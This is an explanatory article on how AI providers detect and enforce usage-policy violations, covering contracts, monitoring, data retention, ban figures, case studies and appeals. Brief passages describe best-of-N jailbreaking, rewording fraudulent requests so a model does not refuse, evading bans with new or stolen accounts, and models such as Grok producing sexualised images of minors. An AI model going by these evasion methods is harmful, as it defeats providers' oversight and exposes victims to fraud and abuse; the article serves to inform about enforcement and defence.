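# What enforces AI providers' usage policies against paying customers

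## What a usage policy is and who can enforce it

AI providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to models that write text and code, make images or carry out tasks on request. Each provider publishes a usage policy that lists what customers may not do with its models. Every policy prohibits fraud and child sexual abuse material, and some also prohibit exam cheating, erotic fiction or weapons design. A usage policy binds customers because they agree to it by contract, not because it is a law, and the provider is usually the first party to act on a breach.

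Private enforcement consists of sanctions that a provider applies itself or seeks in a civil court. Police, prosecutors and regulators carry out public enforcement by applying statutes, and they can fine or imprison even people who never accepted any terms. Fraud is subject to both kinds of enforcement, but much else in a usage policy is subject only to private enforcement.

### How the rules become binding

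People usually accept a usage policy through a broader contract, and hardly anyone signs the policy itself. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the contract for individual ChatGPT users, requires them to follow the company's usage policies, and they agree to the contract by using the service. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) applies the company's usage policy to users of Claude, Anthropic's model, in the same way.

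Businesses that use Anthropic's API agree to a different contract, the *Commercial Terms of Service*. The API is the interface through which a customer's own software sends requests to a model on the provider's computers. The contract starts when the customer consents online or first uses the service, whichever comes sooner. It incorporates Anthropic's usage policy by reference, which makes the policy part of the contract even though it is on a separate web page, so a breach of the policy is a breach of contract. The customer is responsible for all activity under its account and must cooperate with reasonable requests to verify its identity and its use of the service.

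A provider can change its usage policy after a customer has agreed to it. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, requires its business customers to follow its acceptable use policy, including any later updates. Many customers will not notice a change, because users tend not to read terms, as Davidson, Burnat and colleagues observe in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026).

OpenAI once relied more on checks before launch and less on customers' promises. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), developers had to submit their applications for review until October 2022, when OpenAI let them launch without waiting for approval. About two weeks later, in November, it dropped registration and turned to automated and manual monitoring. It still requires prior approval for a few uses, including police and intelligence work and platforms that give third parties direct access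 to its models.

### What the rules forbid

A usage policy prohibits some uses that are already crimes and others that are legal. OpenAI's current list took effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. xAI now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI, and the current version took effect on 14 August (SpaceXSI, 2026). Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from December 2024. The table gives examples from each policy.

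| Provider | Already a crime in most countries | Lawful in many places, but refused |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Scams; child sexual abuse material; breaking into other people's computer systems | Real-money gambling; political campaigning and lobbying; academic dishonesty |
| Anthropic | Phishing; fake identity documents; ransomware | Erotic chats; weapons design; suggesting whom the police should investigate or arrest |
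| Google | Fraud; malware; child sexual abuse material | Pornography; insulting people |
| SpaceXSI | Fraud; hacking; forged documents | Using outputs to develop a competing product; automated decisions on credit or hiring |

Which column an activity belongs in depends on place and time. Betting is legal in Britain but a crime in some other countries. SpaceXSI bans undressing real people in images, which many legislatures have only recently made a crime.

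Who can respond to a use depends on whether it breaks the law or only the provider's policy. When a customer uses a model to defraud pensioners, the police can act even if the provider never notices. When a novelist uses Claude to write an explicit scene between adults, there is no crime to charge, so only Anthropic can respond.

Providers also disagree far more about lawful uses than about crimes. That same explicit scene would breach Google's rules, but neither OpenAI nor SpaceXSI has a general ban on sexual content involving fictional adults. A campaign manager who asks for honest leaflets breaks OpenAI's rule on political campaigning, whereas Anthropic's current election rules target deception, such as false information about voting and robocalls that conceal their artificial origin. Davidson and colleagues compared the policies of these four providers and the Chinese company DeepSeek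 as of November 2025. All five prohibited illegal activity, incitement to violence and abuse of the platform itself, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had dedicated rules on weapons development and on surveillance and policing. If one provider turns a customer away for a lawful use, the customer can therefore often buy the same help from another.

Because the rules are private, a provider can also waive them. OpenAI grants named partners exceptions case by case, and Anthropic may write different restrictions into contracts with certain government customers.

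### Five routes to a model

A provider's power over a customer depends on how the customer reaches the model. The most direct route is a consumer subscription. Businesses more often use the API or a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Azure, which rents out models alongside storage and computing power. Many people use a model through another company's app, without dealing with the model's maker. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers set in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model.

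| Channel | Who holds the contract | Who can see the prompts | Who can cut access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscription | User and provider | Provider | Provider |
| Direct API | Business and provider | Provider, within the limits of any agreement not to store them | Provider |
| Cloud platform | Business and cloud company, often with the developer's terms on top | Usually the cloud company | Cloud company; the developer mostly has to work through it |
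| Third party's app | User and app company; app company and provider | App company and provider | App company for one user; provider for the whole app |
| Downloaded weights | User and developer, through a licence | Only whoever runs the model | Nobody |

Business customers own the prompts they send through an API, but those prompts are not wholly private. The May 2025 text of OpenAI's Services Agreement, its contract for API and business customers, lets the company use customer content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse. ConductAtlas (2026) dates the version now in force to 1 January 2026. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes automated scans and manual checks of traffic on the Gemini API. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), an employer's ChatGPT Enterprise administrators may also be able to read their colleagues' content and suspend their access.

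A customer who buys through a cloud platform or reseller orders from one company but must follow another's rules. Anthropic (2024) wrote its own terms for customers who used Claude through Vertex, Google's cloud platform. Among other things, these terms limited use to countries that Anthropic supports. Anthropic's terms for orders through Carahsoft, which sells software to US public bodies, keep the usage policy clause from its ordinary contract.

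When someone uses a third party's app, the AI provider typically knows the app company's account but not who the user is, so providers make the app company responsible. OpenAI can ask a business customer to suspend an end user who breaks the rules, and can suspend that user itself if the customer doesn't act promptly. Anthropic's commercial terms let it suspend the customer's entire service over a single user's violation. An honest app company can lose its product this way, so it has a strong reason to police its users.

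### From a refusal to a prison sentence

A model's refusal stops one request but does not sanction the customer, who can send another. Anthropic states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. Refusals also do not reliably match the written rules. Around New Year 2026, Grok produced sexualised images of minors at users' request, although xAI's policy forbade this, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026).

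Sanctions proper begin with the account. A provider needs no court for any of these:

- A warning, or a cap on how much the customer can use. Anthropic lists warnings, throttling and limits ahead of suspension.
- Suspension. Under its commercial terms Anthropic needs only a reasonable belief that the customer or one of its users is breaking the rules, and it accepts no liability for the losses that follow.
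- Termination, the permanent closing of the account. For business customers this can be slower than suspension: both Anthropic and OpenAI give a customer in material breach 30 days to put things right before they end the contract on that ground.
- Loss of money or of other services. Under OpenAI's *Service credit terms* the company can cancel a customer's prepaid balance when it ends the service. A business that promised a minimum spend must pay the unspent part at once if OpenAI terminates the agreement. Repeated violations of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* can lead to restrictions on the whole Google account, which for many people also holds their email and photographs.

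To do anything more, a provider needs an arbitrator or a court. To recover money, it must normally go to an arbitrator, a private judge who decides the dispute in place of a court under the contract. If the customer does not pay the award, a court must enforce it. A provider can ask a court directly for an injunction, which is an order to stop. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, exempt requests for injunctions from arbitration when the aim is to stop abuse of the service. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, reported that no model maker had yet sought either remedy under its terms, and they doubted that the terms would be enforceable.

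Only a public authority can search premises, impose a regulatory fine or bring a criminal charge, and only a criminal court can send someone to prison. They can do so even if the customer has not breached the usage policy. A provider can report a customer to the police, and OpenAI and SpaceXSI both commit to reporting child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house that passes such reports to police.

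### A fraud firm on the API

Larkfield Recoveries is an invented company whose four staff pose as lawyers and write to people who have already lost money to scams. They promise to recover the money for an upfront fee but never recover any. To write to thousands of victims at once, Larkfield opens an API account with a provider whose terms resemble Anthropic's.

The provider's first chance to stop the scheme is at sign-up. If it checks who owns Larkfield and what the company does, Larkfield may give up, or at least leave real names on file. The provider learns very little if it asks only for an email address and a payment card.

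Larkfield's software then starts sending requests. The model may refuse one that openly describes a fraud, so the staff ask for a courteous letter about a legal fee instead. Henderson and Lemley raise the same difficulty with phishing emails, which can look identical to harmless ones. The provider is more likely to suspect fraud after seeing thousands of letters in the names of different law firms, or after a victim complains. Either way, it needs some record of what the account did, and it would have much less of one if it had agreed not to store prompts.

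Once it has grounds, the provider suspends the account. This delays Larkfield by perhaps a day. The staff can register again with another card. Anthropic prohibits this as ban evasion, but must detect it before it can act. They can also move to a different provider, buy access from an unauthorised reseller, or download an open-weight model, which leaves no account to suspend.

The provider could pursue Larkfield for breach of contract. Anthropic's commercial terms, as written, cap damages at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months, so a firm that had spent $2,000 would owe at most $2,000. The cap does not apply to indemnities. If a victim sued the provider over the letters, Larkfield would have to defend the claim and pay any judgment, but this would protect the provider only if Larkfield could be found and still had money.

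Police can become involved in two ways. The provider may report a customer on its own initiative, or detectives who already have a victim's complaint may serve a subpoena or warrant for the account's data, which works even if the provider never suspected anything. In the second case, Anthropic's commercial terms require it to notify the customer of the disclosure unless the law forbids that, so investigators who want secrecy need a legal bar on notification.

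A prosecutor would then charge Larkfield's staff with fraud, under statutes that also cover letters typed by hand. The charge would rest on the lies to the victims, and the usage policy would hardly matter. If the four had run a lawful lobbying business on OpenAI's models, they would have broken a usage policy just as clearly, but the worst they could expect would be a closed account and a civil claim.

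## How providers find out about violations

Larkfield, the hypothetical fraud firm, will not report itself, and its victims cannot tell which company's model wrote the letters they received. The best evidence is the traffic between Larkfield's software and the model, which few outsiders see. Providers therefore search that traffic, first with software and then with human reviewers.

### From a flag to a decision

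OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, sets out the steps. Software scans users' messages and behaviour and flags whatever may break the rules. The tools differ in what they can find:

- Classifiers are models trained to sort content into categories. One might score each message for the likelihood that it seeks help with fraud, and flag any message above a set score. Classifiers can recognise wording that nobody has used before, but they make mistakes.
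- Hash matching turns a file into a short code and compares it with the codes of known child abuse images. It rarely flags the wrong file, but it cannot recognise a new image.
- Blocklists hold terms or web addresses that someone has already identified as harmful. OpenAI (2025) takes some of its lists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks down child abuse images online.

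OpenAI uses reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, to detect violations. Anthropic's Safeguards Team designs and runs its detection tools. Anthropic checks uploads to its own services for child abuse material with both hash matching and classifiers (Anthropic, 2026).

Trained staff then read what the software has flagged. OpenAI's reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because software can detect a worrying signal but miss the user's intent. For example, a question about how long a poison takes to act is more worrying after weeks of complaints about a husband than in a chat about a detective novel.

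The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer study. If the offence merits a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately, close the user's other accounts and prevent new ones. It investigates in depth only the few cases that show signs of serious real-world harm, and reports some of them to the police. Users can appeal.

Google may ask business customers of its cloud service to explain flagged prompts. It suspends access if the customer does not fix the problem or if the abuse is severe or repeated.

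### Why software cannot decide alone

Serious violators are rare, so even a good classifier will mostly flag innocent accounts. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a provider has one million accounts, 100 of which belong to violators. A classifier that catches 95% of violators and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else would flag 95 violators and about 5,000 innocent accounts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
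|---|---|---|---|
| Violators | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 5,000 | 994,900 | 999,900 |

Fewer than 2 in every 100 flagged accounts belong to a violator. A provider that banned every flagged account would close 5,000 innocent accounts to stop 95 violators.

The provider could set a stricter threshold, but to get down to one false flag for each true one, it would have to cut the false-flag rate from 0.5% to about 0.01%, and it would then miss more violators. It could instead run a second classifier over the flagged accounts. If the second classifier had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, about 90 violators and 25 innocent people would remain. The errors are likely to overlap, though, since a crime novelist's chapter that misleads one classifier may well mislead the other.

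A human reviewer can read the rest of the novelist's conversation and dismiss the flag. At five minutes each, the 5,095 flags would take one person more than ten working weeks to review.

If violations were more common, say 1 account in 20, the same classifier would produce ten true flags for each false one, and automatic bans would be much easier to defend. In *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older description of its practice, Anthropic reported that some actions followed automatically from rules and thresholds, while people audited the software and decided edge cases. The company probably still works in a similar way. It banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, about 8,000 a day, which leaves little time to review each one carefully.

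### What the provider has to keep

A classifier can check a message as it arrives and then discard it, but many violations, including Larkfield's polite letters, can be detected only by comparing a large number of messages.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes violations that become visible only across many requests, such as espionage and data extortion campaigns. Another example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets past the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that the most sophisticated misuse can extend over several accounts, and that attackers sometimes use credentials stolen from a legitimate company. To notice them, the provider must know what the company's normal traffic looks like.

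Comparing accounts also requires information other than prompts. Two accounts that share a payment card or network address may have the same owner, although a whole university can share one address. OpenAI could hardly close a banned user's other accounts without such a link. It classifies billing information and usage statistics as system data, separate from prompt content, so a promise not to store content does not cover them.

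Anthropic and OpenAI both publish how long they keep content. Anthropic lists its retention periods for individual users in *How long do you store my data?* and for businesses in *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. OpenAI lists its periods for individual users in *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

| Traffic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
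| API prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days |
| Flagged content | Longer where the law requires it or OpenAI needs it to prevent harm | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years |

Deleting an incriminating chat therefore does not necessarily destroy the evidence, and privacy settings do not switch off monitoring. OpenAI may keep temporary chats, which do not appear in a user's history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes. When users of Google's Gemini app stop saving their activity, Google (2026) still uses their chats, with help from human reviewers, to protect itself, its users and the public.

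### Customers whose prompts nobody stores

Banks, hospitals and law firms often cannot let a supplier keep their data. Providers offer approved business customers zero data retention, which means the provider does not store prompts or outputs after answering a request. OpenAI makes these customers responsible for making sure their users follow its policies.

Providers still keep some data under zero data retention. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child abuse material. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and its *API and data retention* allows it to hold flagged content for up to two years even for these customers. But providers lose the ability to see patterns across requests. OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing checks for such customers judged each interaction on its own. Checks of that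 kind would pass each of Larkfield's letters.

Anthropic decided in June 2026 that zero data retention was too risky for its most capable models. Since 9 June it has required 30-day retention for Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and their successors, including from customers who previously had zero retention. In August OpenAI instead offered to keep zero retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two policies. OpenAI's method, Private Safety Processing, leaves the content on the customer's infrastructure or encrypts it with the customer's keys. Automated systems search it for patterns across interactions. OpenAI's staff cannot read the prompts. They see only the type and severity of any alert, which they can use to decide on enforcement.

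Anthropic then announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and began phasing it in this autumn. Customers can store the data in their own cloud account, and flags go directly to them for review. This suits a bank whose employee misuses the model or whose credentials are stolen. It would do little against a customer that deliberately breaks the policy, because the alert would go to the violator. Anthropic limits that risk by choosing which customers are eligible.

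A provider can also withdraw zero retention. OpenAI reserves the right to do so for a specific customer and model if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, and its staff may then read flagged content. It must notify the customer in writing first, which gives a customer who is violating the policy time to leave.

### Traffic on somebody else's platform

When a customer uses a model through a cloud platform, the cloud company often does the monitoring. Microsoft does not give OpenAI the prompts that customers send to OpenAI's models on Azure. Microsoft's software checks for signs of recurring abuse, an AI model reviews a sample of the suspicious traffic, and Microsoft employees read some of it where necessary. If someone splits a scheme between Azure and OpenAI's own API, each company therefore sees only the part on its own service.

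The customers who get the least scrutiny tend to be large. Microsoft lets customers with a dedicated account team apply to have no prompts stored for human review. It may still run automated checks, and if these suggest severe or recurring abuse, it can restrict the customer or ask it to accept human review again. For most of its own models, Google by default does not log suspicious prompts from customers with a master agreement, which bigger organisations typically negotiate. But it can keep flagged prompts from customers on its standard online terms for up to 90 days.

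Anthropic's retention rule for its strongest models departed from this division of labour. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that model makers had never before seen customers' traffic on Amazon's Bedrock platform. Customers who wanted Fable 5 now had to let Amazon send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, where people might review them. One German practitioner on Reddit called this a deal breaker for their company and guessed that many other German and European companies would feel the same. Anthropic has since revised its description to say that the retained data stays within Amazon's or Google's environment, but Google's instructions for Fable 5 still require customers to enable sharing with Anthropic, which does not match that description.

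### Users hidden behind an app

The provider usually knows only the app company's account, so it may not be able to tell whether ten suspicious requests from a tutoring app came from one pupil or ten.

Anthropic advises such customers to store an identifier with each API call and to consider giving every user an ID, so they can trace a violator. Only the app company can match the ID to a person, and a careless or dishonest company may never do so. Larkfield could exploit this by writing its letters through a general-purpose writing app, where its requests would be mixed in with thousands from honest users.

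### The legal basis for reading customers' traffic

In the United States, the federal Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intentionally intercept electronic communications, but several exceptions help providers. Interception is generally lawful if one party to the communication consents. Users consent when they accept terms that describe monitoring, and a provider can also argue that it is a party, since the user is writing to its model. Another exception lets the provider of a communication service intercept messages as far as necessary to run the service or protect its own rights or property. This exception fits a search for customers who break the contract better than a search for threats against a stranger, so consent matters more when looking for threats. The Stored Communications Act, another federal statute, penalises unauthorised access to stored messages but exempts the company that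 provides the service.

State law can be stricter. California requires everyone involved in a confidential communication to consent to its being monitored. A pupil who has never seen the AI provider's terms has not clearly consented to them, so the tutoring company has good reason to disclose the monitoring in its own terms.

Consent is a poor legal basis for abuse monitoring under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because people can withdraw it at any time and a fraudster could do so to avoid being monitored. Legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f), are a more natural basis. The company must have a genuine interest, such as preventing fraud, and must need the data to pursue it. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's. Users can object, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. The case for relying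 on legitimate interests is weakest for data on health, religion or sex life, which people often confide to chatbots, because Article 9 requires an additional justification and they do not qualify as one.

When a business sends personal data to an AI provider, the business is usually the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data, and the provider only processes it on the business's behalf. That division becomes harder to maintain once the provider also reads the data to enforce its own rules. InfoQ noted that companies adopting Fable 5 on Bedrock would have to amend their data contracts and re-examine the legal basis for each use.

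Article 22 of the GDPR also gives human review a legal basis by restricting decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Losing a chatbot subscription may not qualify as such an effect, but a freelance programmer who loses an account they use for work has a stronger case.

### Reports from outside

Providers learn of some violations only when someone else reports them. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists user reports and external notices alongside automated detection, and the company promises to tell people who report content whether it took action.

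Victims often struggle to use this route. A pensioner who receives one of Larkfield's letters can't tell from it which AI model wrote it, if any. The police may be able to identify the provider, because Larkfield's bank statements would show whom it paid.

Malicious software that calls a commercial model needs an API key, a code that identifies the paying account. Security researchers who take the software apart sometimes find this key and can pass it to the provider, which can then trace the account even if it stored no prompts.

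Journalists are most likely to discover misuse when it happens in public or a source inside the organisation talks. Grok posted its sexualised images on the social network X, where anyone could see them. Microsoft acted against an Israeli military customer in 2025 only after press reports about what the customer was storing on Microsoft's cloud. Reporters are unlikely to come across a private chat or a small firm's API traffic, so for most customers the provider's own monitoring is the only check.

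## Warnings, suspensions and bans

Once a provider has confirmed a violation, it must decide what to do about the customer. Most of the public evidence concerns account closures.

### Milder sanctions and linked accounts

When responding to a violation, OpenAI considers how serious it was, what the law requires and whether the user has broken the rules before. It may send only a warning, or stop the user from sharing a piece of content. It can also restrict access to a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT built by a user, without closing the builder's account.

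An even milder sanction is ending the conversation, which some Claude models have been able to do with abusive users since August 2025. In autumn 2026 Anthropic added a rule to its usage policy against repeated and needless cruelty towards its models. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, reported that ending the conversation is the main way of enforcing the rule, which does not explicitly mention bans.

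A ban can extend to the customer's linked accounts. Around 2 November 2026, OpenAI began to limit how many paid accounts could use the same device or payment card, according to *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. These limits make it harder to run accounts in bulk, but a family paying for four subscriptions with one card can look much like a small reseller.

### Anthropic's ban figures

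Anthropic appears to be the only large provider that regularly publishes a count of banned accounts. The table shows its totals for three half-years and percentages calculated from them.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Bans appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
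| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic closed about 63,000 accounts a day and reversed about 42,000 closures in total after appeals. These figures don't show how many of the bans were correct. They can't establish that more than 99% were, or that appeals were almost pointless and Anthropic would rather ban innocent people than miss a violator, as the Chinese outlet 新智元 concluded in *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026).

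Nobody outside the company knows how many of the 11 million unappealed bans were mistakes. Some people who lost an account unfairly probably opened another or gave up, but people who create accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal when they lose one. If 10 million of the closed accounts were throwaways whose owners never appealed, all 398,000 appeals would have come from the other 1.4 million accounts, a rate of 28%, compared with 3.5% across all closed accounts.

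The success rate of appeals is no better as a measure of wrongful bans, because it depends on how strictly Anthropic judges appeals, and a reviewer can wrongly reject or accept one.

The totals don't measure misuse either. They count accounts, and one person can own thousands. They also leave out violators Anthropic hasn't caught, so better detection raises the total even if misuse stays the same. Anthropic also enforces its terms of service and Supported Region Policy, so someone in a country it doesn't serve could lose an account after using Claude only to plan meals.

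### Why the total rose

Anthropic's bans increased almost eightfold from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. The company does not break the total down by reason, so any explanation for the increase is partly a guess.

Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Record Subscriber Growth* (2026) described an analysis of card payments by about 28 million US consumers, which found that Claude's paid subscribers had more than doubled in 2026. If misuse had grown at the same pace, bans would have roughly doubled too, so subscriber growth does not explain most of the rise in bans.

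Bulk registration could account for much of the rest. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes proxy services that resell access to Claude in places where Anthropic does not sell it, and that replace each banned account with a new one. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Producing the 10 million extra bans would take about 500 networks of that size, or fewer if some lost and replaced their accounts many times.

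Anthropic may also have become stricter or better at detection. In August and September 2026, it expanded its systems for spotting violations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The expansion came too late to affect the 11.4 million figure, but it could raise the next total.

Reversals rose about 25-fold over the same period, three times as fast as bans. Anthropic may have automated more decisions and made more mistakes, become more willing to reverse bans, or corrected one large error in a single batch.

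OpenAI publishes no comparable count. Its *Trust & transparency* gives totals for government data requests and child safety reports, but not for closed accounts. Its EU figures are hard to use as a substitute. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions and may record several actions for one piece of content. A total of its EU suspensions would therefore include people who never lost access.

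### The cases that providers describe

Providers publicly describe only a tiny fraction of their bans. Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, added seven cases. The News International's *Openai bans China-linked accounts over fake electricity bill outrage* (2026) reported that in June OpenAI described two groups of accounts it believed were operating from China, one of which made cartoons blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI described two more groups in October. These reports cover a little over fifty operations in more than two and a half years, while Anthropic alone now closes tens of thousands of accounts a day.

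Most of the cases are state-linked propaganda, organised fraud or hacking. OpenAI usually gives each operation a code name and a likely country of origin but seldom names the people behind the accounts. One case from February closely resembles Larkfield. Scammers who were very likely in Cambodia used ChatGPT to pose as at least six fictitious law firms and offered to recover fraud victims' money. They asked for a 15% "service fee" before paying anything out. OpenAI banned the accounts, and the FBI has warned the public about the scheme.

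OpenAI also banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer that together ran a fake dating agency aimed at Indonesian men. Some of the workers had asked ChatGPT for tax advice and given their occupation as "scammer".

The October case from Russia also involved unusually frank users. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reported that the operators ran a sham research centre in Latin America. They mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and OpenAI mostly did not see them use it to create propaganda. Cases like these become public partly because the users described their work to the model. A careful fraudster who asks only for polite letters is less likely to appear in a threat report, even after a ban.

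### 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), published by Anthropic, examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential damage.

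Two-thirds of the users (560) had sought help with writing malware. Only 54 had used Claude for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised computer to others on the same network. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. About 80% of the users had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The scores also depend partly on Anthropic's own software, because Claude graded the users' technical skill and safety classifiers helped assess the damage.

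The sample is not typical of banned customers. The team chose accounts whose activity it knew in enough detail to analyse, and the 832 bans are less than 0.06% of those that Anthropic imposed in the second half of 2025 alone. The study is therefore weak evidence of how common hacking is among the 11.4 million.

A user's skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score (a correlation of 0.28). The number of techniques a user employed was no better a guide to risk. The highest-scoring attacker, a state-sponsored spy operation that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, used about as many techniques as many medium-risk users. It stood out because it had set Claude up to carry out most of the attack itself. A reviewer who prioritized users who looked like experts would therefore miss many dangerous ones.

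Anthropic now also blocks some requests, such as those for ransomware, as they arrive. It runs a verification programme for riskier work that defenders also do, so legitimate security testers have a way to avoid being mistaken for criminals.

### A ban on a toy maker

OpenAI suspended FoloToy, a Singapore toy maker whose $99 teddy bear, Kumma, used GPT-4o to talk to children. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported on its tests of four children's toys. Kumma had explained how to find and light matches, and had discussed sexual matters in detail when the researchers raised them, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025).

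OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days. FOX Business's *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* quotes OpenAI as saying its rules against endangering or sexualising minors covered every developer on its API, and that "we monitor and enforce them". But a consumer group had found the problem by talking to the toy, so OpenAI had either missed it or failed to act on it.

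FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN that the company had withdrawn the bear and all its other AI toys and begun a safety audit, according to CNN's report in CP24, *Sales of AI enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice* (2025). The bear, Kumma, later returned with a different model, and AFP reported, citing the company's website, that it now ran on Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The suspension and the bad publicity prompted FoloToy to examine its product, but OpenAI no longer has any say over what the bear tells children.

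### What a banned customer can do

The obvious remedy for a ban is to appeal to the company that imposed it. Anthropic lets banned users ask for a review. OpenAI accepts appeals by email or through its support service, and says it "may" tell users the details and reasons for a decision, but does not promise to. Some customers must also show identity documents before a provider will restore their account.

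A rejected appeal can be final. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support* (Madbaron, 2026), a ChatGPT user complained that OpenAI had suspended the account in a mistaken mass suspension and rejected an early appeal without human review. OpenAI's staff replied that the ban had come a day before the mass suspension and that a specialist team had manually reviewed the ban. Support staff said they could not reverse the decision or start another review.

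A customer could instead claim that the provider broke the contract, for example by closing an account without grounds. Suspension clauses tend to exclude liability for lost business, so a subscriber may recover little more than an unused subscription fee. European consumers have somewhat better arguments, because the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive lists as potentially unfair a term that lets the seller end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice and without serious grounds. Fraud would be a serious ground, but an unexplained flag might not be.

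Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service (one that stores information for its users) must normally give a statement of reasons when it closes an account over the user's content. The statement must explain the facts, the law or contract term that the service relied on, whether it used automated tools and how the user can object.

The right to an internal complaint procedure, under Article 20, is narrower because it applies only to online platforms, which store users' content and also spread it to the public. Users have at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not leave the decision to software alone. Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, although its decision does not bind either side.

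A private conversation with a chatbot does not clearly fit these categories. OpenAI's report under the Act for 2025 covers ChatGPT, its search feature, GPTs, the developer forum and the Sora 1 video generator. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) lists only some features of Claude.ai as covered. Neither company lists its API, so a business like FoloToy would struggle to rely on the Act. Article 17 also does not require providers to give reasons for acting against deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which would be a further problem for Larkfield.

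Users in the EU can also ask for a copy of their personal data under Article 15 of the GDPR. This may be the best way to recover old chats, and asking quickly reduces the risk that the provider deletes them first.

### Fast bans and lost work

The best argument for banning first and reviewing later is that delay can harm more victims. OpenAI judged that the fake dating agency was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. If OpenAI had left the accounts open for a two-week review, a hundred or more people might have lost money. Advance notice carries a similar risk, since it gives a fraudster time to save files and move elsewhere.

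Suspensions and bans can also seriously disrupt innocent customers' work. In *Account Deactivated* (2026), a subscriber of more than three years described losing over 30 custom GPTs and 15 agents that the business depended on when OpenAI closed the account in July without a clear explanation. A post on a developer site, *Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately*, described a Claude suspension that locked dozens of employees out for 15 hours.

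In early November 2026 many ChatGPT users reported sudden account closures, including some users on the $200-a-month Pro plan. The closures seemed to affect users who shared or resold access the most, but others said they had done neither. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) noted that the reports were unverified and that some users could no longer reach their saved chats. As of 8 November OpenAI had not explained the closures.

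Providers seem to correct mistakes sooner when they affect many people or someone well known. On 5 June 2026 OpenAI restored a batch of wrongly suspended users in under three hours, according to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). When Anthropic suspended Peter Steinberger, the creator of the popular agent software OpenClaw, it reinstated him within hours of the case drawing public attention. By contrast, a security researcher whom OpenAI had banned for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works) waited 11 days for an apology and the account's return.

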